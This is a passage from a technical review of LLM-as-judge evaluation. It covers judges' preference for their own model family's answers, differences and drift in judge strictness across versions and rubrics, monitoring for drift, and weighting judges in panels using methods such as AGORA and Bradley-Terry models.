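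Raw scores can also hide a judge's preference for its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, yet ranked them 2.22 positions higher. This can happen when a judge scores every model more strictly than the other judges do, but is less strict with its own answers.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to prevent self-preference. When the researchers revealed the models' names on 200 of the questions, average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. The study shows that judges disagree about their own answers, but it can't show which judges are right because it has no completed ratings by doctors.

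### Using human scores to account for quality

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, added human scores. Nine models answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers, and three trained annotators scored every answer on the same criteria. The researchers then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = judge's constant + *b* × human score + self term + family term + noise

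The constant accounts for the judge's severity, and *b* measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. The self term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a related model did. The self term is 0.02 if, after adjusting for everything else, the judge scores its own answer 0.02 higher than another answer with the same human score.

The self terms were positive for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, near zero for older Claude models, and negative for Llama 3 8B, which judged its own answers especially harshly on faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, but so were the gaps between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the size of the self-preference.

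These estimates depend on how well the human scores measure quality. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their average Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, was low at 0.28. If the scores miss some of the real difference between models, a strong model's self term can partly reflect its quality.

Other evidence also suggests that the direction varies. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other LLM judges had scored within 0.25 points of each other out of 10. It measured how often a model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, minus how often it chose a given answer in similar pairs written by other models. This difference was +0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat and −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it can also reflect a general preference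 for long or heavily formatted answers. That preference cancels out of the baseline, which counts each pair of other models' answers in both directions, but it still raises the self-preference score of a judge that writes such answers itself.

Own-family preference doesn't appear in every dataset. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted both the human rater's view of each answer and the average view of judges from other families. The remaining preference was within 0.04 standard deviations of zero for all three families tested, and none of the effects was statistically significant.

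### The evaluator quality baseline

Many studies of self-preference count how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one. This can overstate self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution, whoever wrote the wrong one.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this with an "evaluator quality baseline". For each question, they first measured the probability that the judge would choose its own wrong answer over a reference answer. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured the probability again. Only the difference counts as self-preference:

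self-preference = probability of choosing its own wrong answer − probability of choosing another model's wrong answer

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama 3.1 8B chose its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%. Its probability of choosing other models' wrong answers was 0.3 points lower, so it showed almost no self-preference. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers with a probability of 62.0% and other models' with about 43%, a self-preference of about 19 points.

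Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after applying the baseline, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The remaining preference varied widely between models. On MMLU, it rose steadily with size among the Qwen2.5 models, from 2.8 points for the smallest to 19.3 for the largest. On news summaries, GPT-4 instead chose other models' inferior summaries more readily than its own.

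The baseline works best when it is clear which answers are wrong. In open-ended tasks, the two inferior answers may not be equally bad, and the labels came from other LLM judges. If the replacement answer comes from the judge's own family, the baseline also subtracts any preference the judge has for that family.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found more self-preference in newer models. They asked judges whether answers met individual criteria, some of which a program could check. On programming problems, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass code that had failed a test when the code was its own as when it came from unrelated models. The ratio is large partly because GPT-5 rarely made such errors, and partly because its own mistakes are harder to spot. Among answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was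 mostly between 7 and 15. In a comparison closer to Roytburg and colleagues' baseline, the researchers used medical criteria that a majority of five LLM judges had judged both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to have failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own answers 1.46 times as often as Claude's.

Differences in judging ability also affect the column-wise measure, because a judge that chooses almost at random gives every family support close to 0.5. Yi's own judge gave Yi's answers 0.497, compared with 0.421 from the other judges, but a judge choosing at random would produce about the same lift. Random choice can't fully explain Gemma's lift, because it can't alone raise support above 0.5, and Gemma's judge gave its own family 0.543 despite reversing 78.8% of its verdicts when the order changed.

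### Excluding judges

The simplest remedy is to ignore a judge's verdicts on its own family. This removes the preference without requiring an estimate of it, but it discards votes, possibly from the best judge on the panel. In a head-to-head comparison, the judges related to either competitor must both be excluded, since excluding only one would bias the result towards the other's family. A panel of four would be left with two judges, which may disagree.

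Excluding judges from scoring their own family's answers also means that different judges score different answers, so differences in severity can bias the comparison. If family A's judge is lenient and family B's is strict, A's answers are scored without the lenient judge and B's without the strict one, so B's average comes out higher even when the answers are equally good. Panels that exclude judges therefore need to correct for severity as well.

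Model family is also an imperfect guide to which models are related. Pombal and colleagues note that models from different developers may resemble each other because one was trained on the other's output or both were trained on similar data. Excluding judges by developer would not account for these similarities.

A cheaper precaution is to repeat the grading with a judge from another family. *User as Code* (2026), which tests memory systems for chatbots, used Gemini 3 Flash both to write and to judge the answers. Regrading all the answers with Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same rankings on both benchmarks. But Gemini wrote the answers for every system, so even a strong preference for its own writing would have helped them all and might not have changed the rankings.

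### Balancing the panel

A balanced panel includes one judge from each competing family. It keeps every vote, and the judges' preferences for their own families cancel if they are equally strong, but often they are not. Ansari and colleagues' eight judges were a balanced panel and gave GPT-5.6 Sol an average rank of 4.30, ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Leaving each model's own judge out of its average changes these figures to about 4.67 and 4.47, so the two models swap places. Without doctors' ratings, there is no way to tell which order is better.

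Balance is also hard to maintain on a leaderboard. A new developer with no model on the panel gets no vote from a related judge, and adding a judge for every new developer raises the cost and may bring in weak judges.

Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges from different families. On the programming problems, the vote reduced GPT-5's ratio from 20 to about 4 and significantly reduced self-preference for the answers of three of the other four members. On instruction-following tasks, the changes were small and could have been due to chance. They credit the improvement to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, a variety of families, but their regression doesn't support this because it predicts the average self-preference of the individual members instead of the panel's, and it links higher member accuracy to more self-preference.

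Weighting judges by reliability can undo the balance. *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau et al., 2026), a test of child safety, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a weight of 0.70 in a panel of three because that weighting matched human labels best. Any preference Opus has for Claude's answers then enters the panel's score at 70% of its strength, compared with 33% under equal weights. The researchers checked for this by recalculating the results with equal weights and without Opus, and Claude Opus 4.6 still had one of the lower failure rates.

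### Subtracting an estimated preference

The third remedy keeps all the votes and subtracts the estimated preference from each affected score. Spiliopoulou and colleagues recommend this when human scores are available. It discards the least information, but any error in the estimate carries over into the corrected score. If the estimated preference partly reflects real quality, subtracting it penalises a good model for having a related judge.

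Krishna-Kumar and colleagues estimated the own-family effect with a regression that used no human labels and adjusted for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. Judges were less likely to call an answer from their own family unacceptable (an effect of −0.350 on the log-odds). If an unrelated judge would reject an answer 30% of the time, a judge from the same family would reject it about 23% of the time. Adjusting for this effect did not change the order of the models. However, the regression used one term for all three judges, and Ansari and colleagues' results suggest that judges can differ too much for a shared term to suit them all.

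With only one judge, an analyst needs human labels or checkable answers to estimate the judge's preference for its own model family. The judge must also have graded other families' answers.

Comparing two judges from competing families isn't enough to tell which is biased. If judge A gives family A 60% of the wins and judge B gives it 50%, judge A may favour its own family by 10 points, judge B may favour its own by 10, or each may do so by 5. A judge from a third family that wrote none of the answers helps to separate these cases. If it also gives family A 50%, the simplest explanation is that judge A favours its own family, although the third judge may have biases of its own.

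## How strict judges are, and whether their strictness is stable

Subtracting one constant from all of a judge's scores corrects for its strictness only if the judge is equally strict with every answer and its strictness doesn't change over time.

### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The most detailed evidence comes from Sunkavalli's audit of essay marking, which covers the 977 Brazilian exam essays and 1,400 essays in English. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked the Brazilian essays, and eleven of them also marked the English ones.

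Sunkavalli pre-registered the audit, writing down the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. This makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards, although the evidence for the plan's date comes from Sunkavalli's own records. Analyses added later are exploratory and deserve less confidence.

A Brazilian essay can earn up to 200 points, in steps of 40, for each of five skills, for a total of up to 1,000. Each Brazilian essay has one set of human marks, which comes from a website that corrects students' practice essays. Each English essay has marks from two trained raters.

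The table shows the results for the Brazilian essays, in points. A negative gap means the judge was stricter than the human markers. The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the judge's marks and the human ones. The last column shows the error that would remain if the average gap were removed completely, which follows from typical error² = average gap² + remaining error².

| Judge | Average gap | Correlation with human marks | Typical error | Remaining error |
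|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | 0.50 | 183 | 181 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | 0.50 | 165 | 163 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | 0.53 | 165 | 160 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | 0.49 | 166 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | 0.51 | 170 | 161 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | 0.51 | 167 | 155 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | 0.51 | 186 | 156 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | 0.55 | 204 | 160 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | 0.52 | 210 | 159 |
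| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | 0.56 | 216 | 158 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | 0.47 | 216 | 157 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | 0.53 | 243 | 153 |

The most lenient and the strictest judge were 219 points apart (95% interval 212 to 226), or about 44 points per skill, which is more than a full step on the marking scale. In the pre-registered test, all twelve judges except Nova 2 Lite differed clearly from the human standard. Yet all twelve judges' correlations with the human marks fell between 0.47 and 0.56.

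Correlation can't detect severity because it depends only on how far each score lies from the judge's own average. Taking 200 points off every score lowers the average by 200 too, so those distances stay the same. If people give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points, a judge that gives them 200, 400 and 600 has a correlation of 1, but with a pass mark of 600 it fails the second essay, which people would pass. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each have a correlation of 0.53, but their average marks are 149 points apart.

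Quadratically weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, falls when a judge is too strict. But other kinds of disagreement also lower it, so it doesn't measure strictness alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both had a kappa of 0.36, although Opus was 71 points stricter.

The trained raters of the English essays differed far less in strictness than the AI judges. Their average marks were about 1% of the scale apart, while the strictest and most lenient judges were 15% to 33% apart, depending on the set of essays. Eleven judges tend to span a wider range than two people, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the judges' was 8 to 15 times as large. Human raters aren't always this similar in strictness. On the log-odds scale of the Rasch model, the 18 trained raters in Eckes's German exam spanned 4.6 units and Sunkavalli's judges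 spanned 2.7, although scales from different exams are only roughly comparable.

Nearly all the judges were too strict. The twelve gaps average −88 points, and on the English essays every judge marked below the human raters on all four sets. Correcting each judge to match the panel's average would leave the panel 88 points too low. Similarly, in hate-speech rating, all nine of the main models that Sachdeva and Boudol studied identified signs of hate in comments more readily than the median human rater did. Across a larger set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (a correlation of 0.52), but models from the same developer could differ widely, so the developer is a poor guide to a judge's severity.

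### What correcting for severity achieves

After the main analysis, Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Brazilian essays. Each trial fitted a correction to each judge using an anchor set of up to 100 human-marked essays, then measured the error on 400 other essays. A mean offset adds the same number of points to every score. A linear fit also stretches or compresses the judge's scale. An equipercentile mapping converts a score at the judge's 30th percentile, for example, into the human mark at the 30th percentile, so it can reshape the scale in any way that preserves the order of the scores.

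| Correction | Anchor essays | Average error on new essays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Mean offset | 10 | 167 |
| Mean offset | 30 | 162 |
| Mean offset | 100 | 160 |
| Linear fit | 100 | 154 |
| Equipercentile mapping | 100 | 178 |

Ten essays were enough to get most of the gain from a mean offset. The linear fit did slightly better, but the difference was too small to distinguish from sampling variation. The most flexible method did worst because it also fitted chance patterns in the anchor essays.

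No correction came close to removing the error, because most of it doesn't come from severity. The benefit also varies a lot by judge, as the remaining errors in the first table show. Removing the average gap would cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's error from 243 points to 153, making the least accurate judge the most accurate. It would barely help Llama 3.3 70B, which would become the least accurate.

Weights based on raw error would penalise Sonnet 4.6 for an error that a constant correction can fix. After correction, the judges are so similar that weighting them differently would change little. If their errors were independent, the best weight for Sonnet 4.6 would be only 1.4 times that for Llama 3.3 70B. Part of the remaining error comes from the human marks, and correcting a judge can't remove it. Sunkavalli measured the judges one at a time, so the results don't show how much a corrected panel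 would improve on an uncorrected one.

Severity has its largest effect on pass-or-fail decisions. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all Brazilian essays and wrongly passed 1%. After correction with a mean offset based on 100 anchor essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. The correction more than halved the mistakes, but a judge that is wrong about a quarter of the essays shouldn't decide alone who passes. On one set of English essays, measured against the second human rater, the uncorrected judges wrongly failed 11% to 86% of all essays (median 66%), while the first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

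Sunkavalli also ran a pre-registered test of whether severity changes which judge looks best, and found no clear effect. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the Brazilian essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges by weighted kappa before and after. Sixteen pairs of judges changed places, but the largest reversal was 0.029, well below the 0.107 that chance could produce across so many pairs. The test was too weak to rule out smaller effects, which might still matter because the best and worst judges were only 0.20 apart. There is good evidence that severity distorts marks, but no evidence yet that it misleads someone choosing a judge by its agreement with people.

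### Where a constant falls short

A constant correction assumes that a judge is equally strict with weak and strong essays. On the Brazilian essays, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human marks on average and the strongest fifth 216 points below. These figures exaggerate the pattern because each human mark is partly luck. The top group includes essays that the human marker overrated, and anyone marking those essays again would tend to score them lower.

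The English essays allow a fairer test. Sunkavalli grouped them by the first rater's mark and compared the judges with the second rater, whose errors don't affect the grouping. On two of the four sets, all eleven judges became stricter as the essays got better. The third set showed no such pattern, and on the fourth the pattern mostly reversed. These results are exploratory, but they show how correcting a judge by a constant could leave marks too high for weak essays and too low for strong ones.

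Severity can also depend on the question and the subject. Sachdeva and Boudol asked each of nine models ten questions about every comment. In 30 of the 90 model-question pairs, the model's severity differed significantly from its general level. All nine models found hate more readily in comments about Muslims than their general severity predicted, and most found it less readily in comments about gay people. A single correction for each model would not remove these differences.

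Even after a good correction for severity, AI judges and people tend to make their larger errors on different answers. When Cong and colleagues used a model to remove severity from ratings of summaries, the size of the judges' remaining errors had a correlation of only 0.145 with the size of the human raters' across summaries and criteria. The judges did particularly badly on factual consistency. Weak judges don't fully explain the mismatch, because the correlation between remaining errors was still only 0.09 when the analysis included just the seven larger models and the three expert raters, even though the correlation between their estimates of summary quality rose to 0.69.

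### Rubrics, prompts and scales

A judge's severity depends partly on its instructions. Sunkavalli reworded the marking rubric in each language and compared how eleven judges ranked from most lenient to strictest before and after the change. In Portuguese, 3 of the 55 pairs of judges changed places (a Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order). In English, 12 pairs changed places, and the tau of 0.56 fell below the audit's standard of 0.8. The judges still differed greatly in severity under the reworded English rubric, with a spread of 26% of the scale on one set, compared with 33% before. An analyst could therefore expect large differences in severity under a new rubric without knowing which judges would be strict.

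Moving to a different task can change the order even more. Llama 3.3 70B was the most lenient judge of the Brazilian essays, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest. On the English essays, Llama was slightly stricter than Sonnet, marking 19.1% of the scale below the human raters compared with Sonnet's 18.4%. The two collections differ in language, genre and scale, so the cause is unclear. But the form of the rubric alone can have a large effect. Asking for one overall mark instead of five separate ones changed some judges' strictness by up to 0.8 standard deviations of the human marks. Minimizing the randomness of the models' output changed strictness by no more than 9 points out of 1,000.

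Asking for five marks in one reply also lets a judge's overall impression affect every mark, a problem called the halo effect. The pre-registered comparison suggested that judges showed at least as much halo as trained raters, but a later check on matching English essays suggested they showed less. In another exploratory test, asking for each mark in a separate call roughly halved the effect.

The order of the questions affects how strict some models are. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the question order in their survey, the four least capable of the nine models became significantly less likely to report signs of hate. GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers fell by almost half. Asking each question separately mostly preserved the models' ranking by severity, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

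In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the sentiment and toxicity of sentences using three prompts and four scales, which gave 120 designs for each task. They converted every rating to a scale from 1 to 7 and compared it with the average of 10 or 15 human ratings.

The average gap was much smaller than in essay marking, at 0.07 points for sentiment and 0.16 for toxicity. Each model tended to lean in the same direction on both tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model is the main source of disagreement, but their toxicity results support this less clearly. Changing only the scale shifted the average toxicity rating by 0.19 points, compared with 0.15 for changing only the model. Most of the scale effect came from a scale from −3 to +3, on which models tended to rate toxicity too high, perhaps because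 they took zero to mean "neutral". Without that scale, the effect of changing scale fell to 0.07.

The same models also decided whether 600 answers to difficult exam questions matched the correct answers. They were right 96.5% of the time on average, although part of the answer key came from the judges' own agreement, which makes them look more accurate. Judges with similar accuracy differed greatly in strictness. Gemini 3.7 Flash was right 94.1% of the time, and 97% of its mistakes were accepting wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Terra was right 95.6% of the time, and only 41% of its mistakes were of that kind. Another Gemini model had written the answers, so own-family preference may explain part of the difference. More detailed prompts made judges stricter. Wrongly accepted answers fell from 81% to 52% of mistakes, while accuracy hardly changed.

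### What averaging three judges removes

Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested whether plain averaging reduces the effect of judges' severity. Averaging three different models that shared a prompt and scale reduced the average bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. When the prompts and scales could differ too, the reductions were 37% and 35%. Adding a second judge helped most, and adding judges beyond the third helped little.

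Averaging works here because some models rate too high and others too low. It would have helped much less with the Brazilian essays, where eleven of the twelve judges were too strict. On average, a single judge's mean mark was 93 points above or below the human mean. Every possible group of three judges was also too strict, with an average bias of 88 points, only 5% lower.

### New versions of the same judge

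Sunkavalli's audit included five version changes, and all five shifted severity by more than chance could explain. In the table, a positive change in severity means the newer model was more lenient.

| Change of version | Change in severity (points) | Change in weighted kappa (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
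| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 to grade essays from one year to the next would see marks fall by 133 points even if the students wrote equally well. In an exploratory simulation, correcting each version with 100 anchor essays removed this false decline on average, though a single correction was typically off by about 7 points.

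The pre-registered hypothesis was that version changes would shift the judges' severity but not their agreement with people. The data refuted it, because agreement, measured by weighted kappa, also changed in four of the five cases. All the judges ran on Amazon's hosting platform, so a change in the platform's software could account for some of the differences.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this problem by using freely downloadable models, whose files they could hold fixed. In a pre-registered study, three pairs of neighbouring versions scored machine-learning research proposals. The results contradict a common belief that newer judges are stricter and show three ways a judge can change.

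Qwen 3.6 differed from Qwen 3.5 mainly in being more lenient, by 0.33 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was on average about as strict as Gemma 3, and the difference of 0.11 standard deviations could be due to chance. But Gemma 4 was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so adding a constant to its scores would move one of these groups in the wrong direction.

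Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It wrote specific comments on each one, but its scores contained very little information, so it should get almost no weight on this task. The failure depended on the prompt and the task, since rewording the prompt restored some of the variation and the model could still tell good code reviews from bad ones.

For both Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line conversion from old scores to new ones explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Some of that variation is noise, but turnover in the top 30% of proposals was 12 to 35 percentage points higher when switching versions than when rerunning the same version.

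### Detecting a change

The simplest check is to have both versions of the judge mark the same essays, so that differences in essay quality cancel, and test whether the average difference in marks is zero. In Sunkavalli's exploratory tests, this check detected four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time with 20 essays, with false alarms in 4% to 6% of cases. Detecting the 19-point change in Claude Opus took about 100 essays. Tracking weighted kappa instead was less efficient and detected the large Sonnet change only 77% of the time with 20 essays.

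This check needs no human marks, but it does need scores from the old version. Users should save those scores early, because a model can become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did partway through the audit.

Continuous monitoring is harder because repeating a test with a 5% false-alarm rate after every new score gives it many chances to raise a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated such tests on simulated streams of chatbot evaluations in which nothing had changed, and 75% of the streams produced a false alarm.

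Li's alternative uses a series of bets that the gap between judge and human scores has moved from its original average. The judge regularly rescores items from a human-labelled anchor set to settle the bets, and an alarm is raised if a stake of 1 grows to 100. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, so the chance of this is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts. Ten such series run at once, one for each direction of change in each of five criteria, so the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%. In the simulations it was 3%.

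The anchor set also helps distinguish a change in the judge from a change in the product it evaluates. The anchor answers never change, so their scores can shift only if the judge does. Li tested this by giving the judge a stricter prompt, which made the product look worse. With the most patient setting, the monitor correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on chatbot answers and in all 120 on summaries.

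Detecting a subtle change in a judge takes many anchor items. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised average scores on most criteria, by at most 7% of the scale. With 50 anchor items and a check after every 20 new answers, the monitor detected the change in 7% of runs. With 200 items and a check after every five answers, it detected the change in every run on chatbot answers and 83% of runs on summaries. The monitor needs more items than Sunkavalli's test, perhaps partly because it compares each new gap with the original average instead of with the same item's earlier gap.

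Monitors that track only the average could miss a change like Gemma's. Zhang and Yang therefore propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new version is used. The user first checks whether the scores still separate good proposals from bad ones, and rejects the judge if they don't. The user then checks whether the order of the proposals has changed more than it does between two runs of the same version. If it has, the user should rescore everything or keep the old judge. Zhang and Yang recommend correcting the scores only if the order has stayed stable.

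Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing most of their data, and the categories overlap. On the full set of proposals, even Qwen's ranking changed more than noise could explain, although they treat Qwen's change mainly as a constant shift. The audit was still useful for a later switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, which it classified as a correctable shift towards strictness. On a larger set of proposals, the two versions gave different pass-or-fail verdicts in 33% of cases, and a correction fitted to the anchors reduced this to 19%.

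## Benchmark tests of weighting without human labels

Correcting a judge against an anchor set requires human labels, which many panels lack. Several methods instead estimate each judge's reliability from the panel's own verdicts. Their developers have tested them on benchmarks that have human labels, using the labels only to check the results.

### How agreement stands in for accuracy

As with votes, these methods infer a judge's accuracy from how well it agrees with the others. They assume that the judges agree mainly because their scores reflect the quality of the answers.

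*AGORA* works through a simple case with numerical scores. Each judge's reliability is the correlation between its scores and true quality, and the correlation between two independent judges is the product of their reliabilities. In a panel with reliabilities of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the best judge's average correlation with the others is 0.44 and the worst judge's is 0.26, so ranking the judges by their average correlation puts them in the right order.

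In the same panel, a plain average of the five judges already removes much of the noise, so even the best possible weights raise the panel's correlation with true quality only from 0.86 to 0.89. Those weights give the strongest judge almost five times the weight of the weakest.

A judge gains weight by agreeing with the others, whatever the reason for the agreement, so a judge that ignores formatting can lose weight if all the others reward Markdown. *AGORA* therefore warns that its combined scores inherit any bias that all the judges share.

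### How AGORA fits its weights

The AGORA method describes each judge with a set of thresholds, which capture its leniency, and a discrimination α, which captures its reliability. It uses the graded-response model, which Samejima developed in 1969 for educational tests:

probability that judge *j* gives a score of *k* or more = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*j* × quality − threshold *jk*))

Quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a judge's threshold for giving a 4 or more is 0. If its α is 2, it gives at least a 4 to 88% of answers with a quality of 1 and to 12% of answers with a quality of −1. If its α is 0.2, those figures are 55% and 45%, so its scores contain little information. Lowering the threshold to −1 makes the judge more lenient, so it gives at least a 4 to 73% of average answers instead of 50%.

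The model gives each judge a separate threshold for each step of the scale, so it can also describe a judge that rarely uses the extremes. On a five-point scale, it needs five numbers per judge, compared with 20 for Dawid-Skene.

Like Dawid-Skene, AGORA alternates between estimating the answers' quality and the judges' parameters:

1. Give every judge an α of 1 and set initial thresholds using the plain averages.
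2. For each answer, use all its scores to calculate how probable each level of quality is.
3. Refit each judge's α and thresholds to match its scores to these quality estimates as closely as possible.
4. Update the estimated correlations between criteria, such as coherence and relevance.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 12 rounds.

A judge whose scores follow the current quality estimates gets a higher α, which gives it more influence over the next estimates. Step 4 lets a score on one criterion inform another, because an incoherent summary is often less relevant too. A penalty on large values stops α from growing without limit when a judge's scores follow the estimates almost perfectly.

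A judge's weight is proportional to the square of α. In this model, the judge's impression of an answer is α times the answer's quality, plus noise of the same size for every judge. Dividing by α puts the impression on the quality scale and leaves noise with a standard deviation proportional to 1/α. The best weight is inversely proportional to the variance of that noise, so a judge with an α of 2 gets four times the weight of one with an α of 1.

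A judge's weight also depends on the answer being scored. A judge that gives a 5 to nearly every good answer contributes little to a comparison of two good answers, even if it separates mediocre answers from poor ones very well.

### AGORA against simpler rules

Ahn, who developed AGORA, tested it on three benchmarks with human ratings: SummEval's 1,600 news summaries, 360 chatbot replies from Topical-Chat, and 19,725 English-to-German translations from WMT22. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and seven freely downloadable models scored every item. Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from these ten models and combined each panel's scores in several ways.

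The table gives the average rank correlation with human ratings, where 1 means an identical order. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest of the five scores and averages the rest. The "best of three others" row shows the highest result in each column among CARE, GLAD and MACE. CARE also models errors that judges share, while GLAD and MACE are crowdsourcing methods.

| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all |
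|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 | .441 | .434 |
| Dawid-Skene | .514 | .561 | .702 | .717 | .420 | .438 |
| Trimmed mean | .536 | .558 | .718 | .705 | .439 | .438 |
| Best of three others | .528 | .559 | .718 | .712 | .445 | .437 |
| AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 | .450 | .439 |

AGORA has the highest figure in every column, and it beat the plain mean in at least 95% of the panels on each benchmark. The gains are small, between .005 and .027. Their consistency is less impressive than it would be across 100 independent panels, because these panels all score the same items and are drawn from only ten judges, so two panels share two or three members on average.

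Some of the gain doesn't require fitted weights. On 50 SummEval items, the trimmed mean achieves two-thirds of AGORA's improvement over the plain mean, but much less on Topical-Chat. The plain median is less dependable. It slightly beats the mean on SummEval but scores .683 on 50 Topical-Chat items, compared with the mean's .715.

Dawid-Skene does worse than the plain mean on all three benchmarks when given 50 items, but better on all three when given the full data. It has many more parameters to estimate and ignores the order of the scale, treating a 4 as no closer to a 5 than to a 1. In *AGORA*'s simulations with five judges and a five-point scale, Dawid-Skene needed roughly ten times as many items to reach the same accuracy, even when its assumptions were correct.

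Weighting also helps someone who doesn't know which judge is best. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest single judge, scored .566 on all of SummEval, .704 on Topical-Chat and .432 on WMT22. A random panel weighted by AGORA did at least as well on average, while the plain mean scored clearly lower than Gemma on SummEval.

### Separating leniency from reliability

AGORA corrects for leniency and weights judges by reliability. Ahn measured the two effects by adding one part of the model at a time. The table also includes a much simpler rule, which drops the judge that agrees least with the others and averages the remaining four.

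| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | .518 | .543 | .715 | .703 | .441 | .434 |
| Leniency thresholds only | .527 | .551 | .713 | .703 | .445 | .435 |
| Thresholds and reliability | .540 | .564 | .723 | .718 | .450 | .439 |
| Full AGORA | .545 | .568 | .728 | .729 | .450 | .439 |
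| Drop the least-agreeing judge | .538 | .562 | .719 | .710 | .452 | .437 |

Reliability weighting adds more than leniency thresholds do in every column. On 50 SummEval items, the thresholds add .009, reliability weighting adds .013, and the links between criteria add .005. On Topical-Chat, the thresholds alone don't beat the plain mean, and reliability weighting accounts for most of the improvement.

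This fits the theory, because every judge scored every item, so a constant difference in severity could not affect the ranking. The thresholds could help only by correcting uneven use of the scale. In a plain average, for example, a judge that spreads its scores from 1 to 5 has more influence than one that uses only 3 and 4, whether or not it is more accurate. Severity may therefore still matter when judges score different items or apply a pass mark, even though the thresholds brought only a small gain here.

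The simple rule in the last row performs almost as well as the fitted weights. Without its links between criteria, AGORA beats the rule by .002 to .008 in five columns and loses by .002 in the sixth. Most of the benefit seems to come from reducing the influence of one poor judge, and fine-tuning the other weights seems to add little. Keeping only the judge that agrees most with the others is a mistake on Topical-Chat, where it scores .674 with 50 items.

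Weighting matters much more when some judges are useless. Ahn added eight judges that scored at random to panels of five or seven. On 50 SummEval items, the plain mean's performance fell from .523 to .410, while AGORA's fell only from .550 to .548. Real judges differ less, but their differences appear to matter in the same way. Their levels of agreement with one another varied most on SummEval, less on Topical-Chat and least on WMT22, and AGORA's gains with 50 items followed the same order. In AGORA's simulations, the method overtakes the mean at 10 to 25 items.

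### Weights for pairwise comparisons

The Bradley-Terry models with judge terms apply the same idea to comparisons. Qian and colleagues' BT-sigma uses the judges' probabilities, while Xu and colleagues' judge-aware ranking model uses wins, losses and ties.

Each team tested its own model. Ahn later tested this kind of model on the AGORA panels, turning scores into comparisons by counting the higher-scored item in each pair as the judge's preference. In the table, "equal votes" means a Bradley-Terry model without judge terms, and the figures are rank correlations with human ratings or votes.

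| Data | Test by | Equal votes | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Qian and colleagues | .494 | .505 |
| Topical-Chat | Qian and colleagues | .585 | .599 |
| NovelEval, 7 queries | Qian and colleagues | .453 | .469 |
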